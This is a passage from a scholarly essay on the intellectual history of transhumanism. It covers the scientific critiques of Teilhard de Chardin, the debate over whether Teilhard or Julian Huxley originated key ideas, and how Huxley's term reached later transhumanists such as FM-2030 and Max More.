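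He also criticised Huxley, who he thought had mostly pointed out similarities between Teilhard's ideas and his own. He said both men had stretched the idea of evolution to cover anything that changes over time. In particular, he denied that genetic evolution and cultural change were two episodes of one continuous process. He was amused that Huxley praised the book but could not accept its reconciliation of Christianity with evolution, pointing out that "this reconciliation is just what Teilhard's book is about!"

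Gentner, a chemist who found Teilhard's vision exciting, made similar objections more politely in *The Scientific Basis of Some Concepts of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*. He pointed out that one could trace many trends through evolution, including skill in flight, sharper eyesight and a more efficient metabolism, and that biologists had no objective reason to call the growth of consciousness the main one. He also quoted Simpson, who knew and admired Teilhard but thought his conclusions came from his religious beliefs. Simpson called him "primarily a Christian mystic and only secondarily a scientist". Teilhard's own remark about finding the Omega Point in his faith supports Simpson's view.

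Medawar accused both Huxley and Teilhard of believing that evolution defies the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder increases in any closed system. The charge was only partly fair to Huxley, who wrote that evolution runs counter to this law but added that it does so with the help of the sun's energy. As Gentner explains, living things can become more ordered without breaking the law if they take in energy and increase the disorder around them. The charge is fairer to Teilhard, who introduced radial energy partly because he thought ordinary energy could not explain life's ascent.

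### Was the test fair?

Huxley stood by Teilhard despite his friends' attacks. His best defence was already in his introduction, where he separated Teilhard's account of human evolution from its Christian ending. This is a reasonable way to use the book, since people can exchange more ideas on a crowded planet whether or not evolution ends in Christ. But Medawar was right that it changes Teilhard's argument, because Teilhard held that humanity could not complete its convergence without Omega.

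Dobzhansky also defended Teilhard in *Teilhard de Chardin and the Orientation of Evolution*. He described some of the attacks as "venomous" and said that Teilhard had been trying to combine science with mysticism and poetry, as he was entitled to do. Readers who took Teilhard's poetic language for scientific description would naturally find it absurd. Dobzhansky's own belief in evolutionary progress rested on intuition, as he admitted that nobody had defined progress rigorously.

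However, he agreed with much of the criticism of Teilhard's biology. He found that Teilhard knew and cared little about genetics, and wrongly believed that mutations add up in a predetermined direction, a theory called orthogenesis. Dobzhansky pointed out that this contradicts Teilhard's own description of evolution as "groping". Species that grope will often fail and die out, but their extinction would be hard to explain if an inner force guided them all.

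Teilhard deliberately called his book a scientific treatise in his 1947 preface, which he wrote with the censors in Rome in mind. Dobzhansky was too generous in thinking that he had made the claim "in an unguarded moment". In a postscript written about ten years after he began the book, Teilhard again insisted on the "perfect scientific legitimacy" of his views. He had a strong motive for calling the book science, but he also seems to have meant it. Medawar was therefore entitled to judge it as science, and by that standard its central claims about atoms, radial energy and the direction of evolution fail.

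That does not settle its value as anything else. Ian Barbour, whom *The Phenomenon of Teilhard* cites, listed five ways to read it: as evolutionary science, poetry and mysticism, natural theology, Christian theology, or process philosophy, which treats change as more basic than fixed things. Medawar's review does not affect most of these readings. His sneers at Teilhard's "intellectually unexacting kind of science" are irrelevant to the argument, since Teilhard could have been a mediocre palaeontologist and still been right.

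Catholic critics objected that Teilhard blurred the distinction between nature and the supernatural, making salvation look like the last stage of evolution. A review of Charles Raven's book *Teilhard de Chardin Scientist and Seer* suggests that Teilhard's Catholic defenders preferred to play down this tendency or to cite his explicit disclaimers. In June 1962 the Holy Office warned that Teilhard's works contained ambiguities and serious errors that offended Catholic doctrine.

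## Who influenced whom, and what later transhumanists took from them

Huxley began writing about transhumanism five years after he met Teilhard, and their theories overlap in many places. Andrew Pilsch, in a 2017 book on transhumanism, concluded that the friendship produced the idea. He called Huxley's 1957 essay "very Teilhardian" and wrote that the two men's collaboration "directly led" to it. Dunér rejects this. She compared what Huxley wrote before and after meeting Teilhard and found some new words but no radical change.

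### What the two men said about it

Teilhard would have agreed with Pilsch. In a letter to Leroy of 1 January 1951, he claimed to have "strongly influenced" Huxley. He wrote this six weeks before Huxley's private note on Eliot's play, so he cannot have meant the word "transhumanism" or the lecture that introduced it. He was also hardly neutral, since Rome had just turned down his main book again and Huxley was a famous scientist who took him seriously. He later complained that Huxley could not rise above his initial plane, which suggests he did not think he had won Huxley over.

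In his introduction to Teilhard de Chardin's book, Huxley says he had been looking for an ideological basis for humanity's further cultural evolution, and for the place of the individual personality in it. Teilhard's writings, conversation and letters later "much aided" this search. Some of this acknowledgement may be courtesy, and it comes directly after a list of the ideas Huxley had reached on his own. Still, it suggests that he got more from Teilhard than vocabulary. Teilhard's most likely influence was on Huxley's view of the person's place in evolution, although Dunér shows that the war and its aftermath had also changed how Huxley saw the individual.

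Pilsch relies mainly on a close reading of Huxley's 1957 essay and 1959 introduction. Dunér objects that a reader who starts with these texts may think their themes were new to Huxley. Pilsch also weakens his own case by arguing that Huxley misread Teilhard in both texts, because if Huxley's transhumanism rests on a misreading, a good part of it must have come from Huxley himself.

### Who had each idea first

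The dates mostly support Dunér. Teilhard's dates are less certain than Huxley's because Church authorities in Rome kept so much of his work out of print, and some of his ideas may be older than the table shows.

| Idea | Huxley's earliest known use | Teilhard's earliest known use | Who credited whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical point | 1913, by his own account; on a graph of 1917 | *The Phenomenon of Man*, written 1938–40 | Huxley said he reached it independently |
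| Progress in evolution | First book, 1912; definition in notes of 1917 | *The Phenomenon of Man* | Teilhard borrowed openly from Huxley, according to Dunér |
| Evolution becoming conscious of itself | *Essays of a Biologist*, 1923 | *The Phenomenon of Man* | Teilhard credited Huxley |
| Convergence | *The Uniqueness of Man*, 1941 | *The Phenomenon of Man* | Huxley said he reached it independently |
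| Noosphere | After he met Teilhard in 1946 | 1925 | Huxley credited Teilhard |
| "Psychosocial" | Late 1940s | Before Huxley, if Dunér is right | Huxley wrote as if the wording was his own |
| "Trans-human" | February 1951, as "transhumanism" | *L'Énergie humaine*, 1937 | Huxley named Eliot |

Huxley had most of the ideas early. In *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, Birx (2015) counts critical thresholds among the four major ideas of Teilhard's system, but Huxley was using the idea of a critical point in his twenties. The two men arrived at convergence at nearly the same time. Teilhard had just finished his manuscript in Peking when Huxley's book appeared, and neither is likely to have seen the other's work before writing his own.

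The clearest borrowing between the two men was Teilhard's use of Huxley's phrase about evolution becoming conscious of itself. Teilhard repeated it often, and Dunér says he always credited Huxley. She also says that he took ideas of progress from Huxley, and that his belief in progress followed from his Christian faith. Both can be true, since he would have believed in progress without Huxley, but Huxley's biology helped him describe it. Charles Raven, an early writer on Teilhard, thought that Huxley had also introduced him to a British point of view, which affected his vocabulary and how he presented his philosophy.

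Teilhard's strongest claims to have influenced Huxley concern vocabulary. He certainly used "noosphere" before Huxley did, although the philosopher Édouard Le Roy, who used it in lectures in 1927, said that he and Teilhard had arrived at the idea together. It is more doubtful that Huxley took "psychosocial" from him. Dunér says that he did, but she also notes that psychologists had used the word since the late nineteenth century and that biologists were using it between the wars. Huxley could easily have found it elsewhere.

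The scholar Richard Doyle has reported finding a letter from Teilhard among Huxley's papers that uses the word "trans-human". If Teilhard sent it before February 1951, Huxley had seen the word there before he noticed it in Eliot, and Teilhard was probably a second source for the name. He would still not be the source of the outlook, because Huxley had described managing evolution as humanity's role in 1936, ten years before they met.

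We can tell from dates that Huxley did not need Teilhard for an idea, but not how much Teilhard encouraged him to keep promoting it. Dunér accepts that the friendship energised him. She also considers whether Teilhard revived a more mystical way of writing that Huxley had avoided in the 1920s and 1930s. But in 1923 Huxley had written that mind was in some sense "universally present in all phenomena", which sounds like Teilhard but cannot have come from him. Dunér thinks age and position explain much of Huxley's later boldness. He was already famous and a fellow of the Royal Society, so he had less to lose by looking unscientific.

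### Huxley's other sources

When Huxley published his transhumanism lecture in 1951, he listed several recent books that had contributed to his thinking. They were by the philosophers Raymond Aron and Susanne Langer, the biologists Bernhard Rensch and George Gaylord Simpson, the mathematician Jacob Bronowski, and Lancelot Law Whyte, a Scottish physicist and philosopher. He did not mention Teilhard, but he was listing books and Teilhard's main book was still unpublished, so the omission is only weak evidence against Teilhard's influence.

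In *The Next Development in Man* (1944), Lancelot Law Whyte wrote that humanity was going through a "far-reaching transformation" and needed a new form of thought, which he called "unitary". He taught that everything changes and nothing permanent lies underneath. In his 1951 lecture, Huxley divided all views of the universe into four kinds, according to whether they were dualistic or unitary and whether they saw the world as static or as a process. He classed Plato and Descartes as dualistic and static, Hegel and Marx as dualistic and processual, and Buddhism and Spinoza as unitary and static. Transhumanism, he claimed, was the first to be unitary and processual. This sounds a good deal like Whyte, whom Huxley had brought into a discussion circle called the Idea-systems Group. The group held its ninth meeting in March 1951, between Huxley's note and his lecture.

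Whyte was one of many. Dunér points out that Dobzhansky, Simpson and other leading evolutionists also believed in some kind of evolutionary progress, and that Aldous Huxley was writing about transcendence at the same time. She concludes that calling Teilhard the main influence is an oversimplification. She is right about the theory as a whole, though no one on Huxley's list came as close as Teilhard to his view of humanity's future.

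### Two ideas of directed evolution

The two men differed most about who was in charge of evolution. Huxley thought humanity had to direct it because nobody else could. In 1963 he called man one of the "spearheads or torchbearers, or trustees" of cosmic advance. Before the war he had wanted scientific experts to do much of the planning. Teilhard also wanted people to direct evolution, but he thought their future was ultimately the work of God.

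Huxley and Teilhard agreed more about the means. Both wanted more research, a better organised common pool of knowledge, and eugenics. Teilhard relied more on love and the linking of minds. Huxley was more interested in techniques that individuals could use on themselves, including meditation and possibly drugs. He even considered electrical stimulation of the brain, and told people who found this too materialistic that "electric happiness is still happiness".

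Huxley's goal, the fulfilment of human possibilities, has no obvious end, because each generation could discover possibilities that the last had not imagined. Teilhard's theory had a definite end, union in Christ, but only readers who shared enough of his faith would want to reach it.

Huxley did not think success was assured. He thought people could not escape their responsibility for evolution but could still ruin the planet. Teilhard allowed for failure in places, but his confidence in Omega made him almost certain of ultimate success. An atheist who removes Omega from the theory also removes this assurance, and what remains looks much like Huxley's position.

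### How Huxley's word reached the later movement

Several writers passed on Huxley's word in the 1960s. In *Cyborg: Evolution of the Superman* (1965), D. S. Halacy borrowed Huxley's concept of the transhuman to describe a superior being who knows its potential and works toward it. Halacy's being would do so with implants, transplants and other machinery. In 1967 the psychologist Abraham Maslow recommended Huxley's word "trans-humanistic" to a colleague with whom he had founded the *Journal of Humanistic Psychology*. The following year, the journal reprinted Huxley's essay and Maslow wrote of a coming "transhuman" psychology in a new preface to *Toward a Psychology of Being*.

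F. M. Esfandiary, an Iranian American writer who later renamed himself FM-2030, probably got the word from these books. He taught futurist courses in New York and did much to popularise "transhuman", which he used for people whose behaviour prepared the way for a posthuman future. He said only that he must have hit on the word while teaching. But Dunér found Halacy's and Maslow's books among Esfandiary's reading from the years when he began to use it, which is good circumstantial evidence for an indirect debt to Huxley.

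Robert Ettinger, who founded the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, used the word "transhumanity" in *Man into Superman* (1972). He later could not remember where he had first come across it. He quoted Teilhard in the book, yet claimed that no recognised philosopher, scientist or writer shared his goal of superhumanity and immortality.

The philosopher Max More gave the later movement its first systematic statement in 1990, in an essay for his magazine *Extropy*. His followers called themselves Extropians, after his word for the opposite of entropy, or disorder. More has said that Huxley's use of "transhumanism" came to light "years after the term was independently coined" by the new movement. But the issue that carried his essay also recommended Albert Rosenfeld's *Prolongevity II*, a book on extending life that mentions "Sir Julian Huxley's 'trans-humans'". A glossary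 in the magazine the next year credited "transhuman" to Huxley and "transhumanism" to More, though neither man was the first to use the term credited to him. By 1993 Huxley's name had disappeared from the entry.

Max More may have added "-ism" to "transhuman" himself without knowing of Huxley's essay, since it is an obvious step. But he knew of Huxley's connection with the idea.

By 1998 some Extropians were calling Huxley the first transhumanist. In *Re: The first transhumanist: Julian Huxley*, a message to the group's e-mail list, Quinn (1998) replied to the writer Damien Broderick, who had called Huxley an "extremely important evolutionary thinker" but regretted that he had fallen for "that loony fraud Teilhard". Quinn agreed that Huxley had fallen for Teilhard, but pointed out that Huxley's preface was sceptical and that what he liked was the noosphere. Two people cannot speak for a movement,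 but their exchange shows that its members were discussing Huxley as a predecessor and that at least one of them found Teilhard an embarrassment.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more polite in "A History of Transhumanist Thought" (2005). He acknowledged Teilhard's vision of a global consciousness but wrote that it had not caught on among transhumanists, and he objected to mixing mysticism with science. He thought transhumanism had more in common with the liberal, utilitarian philosophy of John Stuart Mill. Natasha Vita-More has gone further in separating the movement from Huxley, calling the suggested connection a "misconception". She says his transhumanism was about creating a better environment, but his proposals for changing human heredity contradict this.

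Eugenics gave later transhumanists a good reason to distance themselves from Huxley, but Dunér also suggests a simpler one, that people who think they are inventing the future may not care to look for predecessors. When More changed his name from O'Connor, *Extropy* explained that the old name had links to Ireland, which suggested backwardness.

### Inherited or found again

Later transhumanists most clearly inherited the word "transhuman", along with some of Huxley's story about evolution. The futurist Willis Harman, for example, drew on Huxley when he described humans as "trustees of evolution on this earth" and expected evolution to make a leap. By the 1980s, the belief that evolution was speeding up and that people must now take control of it was common among futurists, many of whom could find it without reading Huxley.

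Other resemblances may be coincidence. In the 1960s Huxley described the evolution of mind as "anti-entropic", and twenty years later More built a philosophy on "extropy". Huxley told humanity to grow up and take responsibility for evolution, and in 1999 More wrote a letter to Mother Nature announcing that humanity's childhood was over. Both men were inspired by Nietzsche and lived in a culture that had absorbed Darwin, so they could have reached the same images separately. Dunér finds the likeness uncanny at times but does not claim it proves that Huxley influenced More.

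Teilhard's strongest link to later transhumanism is the technological singularity, a predicted point at which technology advances so fast and intelligence becomes so powerful that no one can foresee what follows. Steinhart (2008), in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, argues that Teilhard was "almost surely the first" to discuss it. He adds that Teilhard supported genetic engineering and foresaw a global system of computing and communication. Teilhard's Omega and the singularity both come at the end of an accelerating process and involve minds far beyond ours. But people or their machines would produce the singularity, whereas Omega already exists and God brings humanity to it. The theologian Ilia Delio, whom P2P Foundation quotes, objects that Teilhard wanted to deepen the biological process of life, not use technology to escape its limits. She is right about his final aim, but he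 did hope that science would gain control of heredity and perhaps reshape brains. Teilhard anticipated the idea of runaway intelligence, but not the secular singularity that most transhumanists expect.

Christian transhumanists have been more willing to claim Teilhard. The Christian Transhumanist Association says on its page about his main book that he first proposed many of the concepts of transhumanism between the 1930s and the 1950s. Huxley proposed several of the most important ones earlier. Lambert (2020), in *Teilhard de Chardin et le « transhumain »*, finds a contradiction in Teilhard's vision of human evolution, but thinks that its ethics of fraternity and charity could correct dangerous tendencies in recent transhumanism.

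### What the later movement changed

Huxley thought mainly about the species, while the transhumanists of the 1980s and 1990s thought about the individual. Many of them were libertarians who distrusted any central plan for improving humanity. Max More developed the idea of "morphological freedom", the freedom to alter one's body at will. FM-2030 asked how he could be free if he had not chosen his body, brain, sex or skin colour. Huxley came closer to this view in his later eugenics, which stressed consent, but he still wanted individual choices to improve the population as a whole. He also wanted to protect the rest of nature and helped to found the World Wildlife Fund, whereas FM-2030 considered saving endangered species a waste of resources.

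The new transhumanists were also willing to change the body far more than Huxley was. They discussed nanotechnology, merging humans with machines, and copying minds into computers. Huxley showed interest in 1963 when the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested connecting brains through machines, but Huxley's own proposals always kept human beings organic. Some later transhumanists did not think intelligence needed biology.

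Later transhumanists differed from Huxley most sharply over death. Huxley had considered the possibility of immortality, but he mostly hoped that having a part in evolution's future would keep people from feeling insulted by having to die. Max More did not find that consoling. He wrote that no philosophy could satisfy if it praised the advance of intelligent beings yet condemned every individual "to rot into nothingness".
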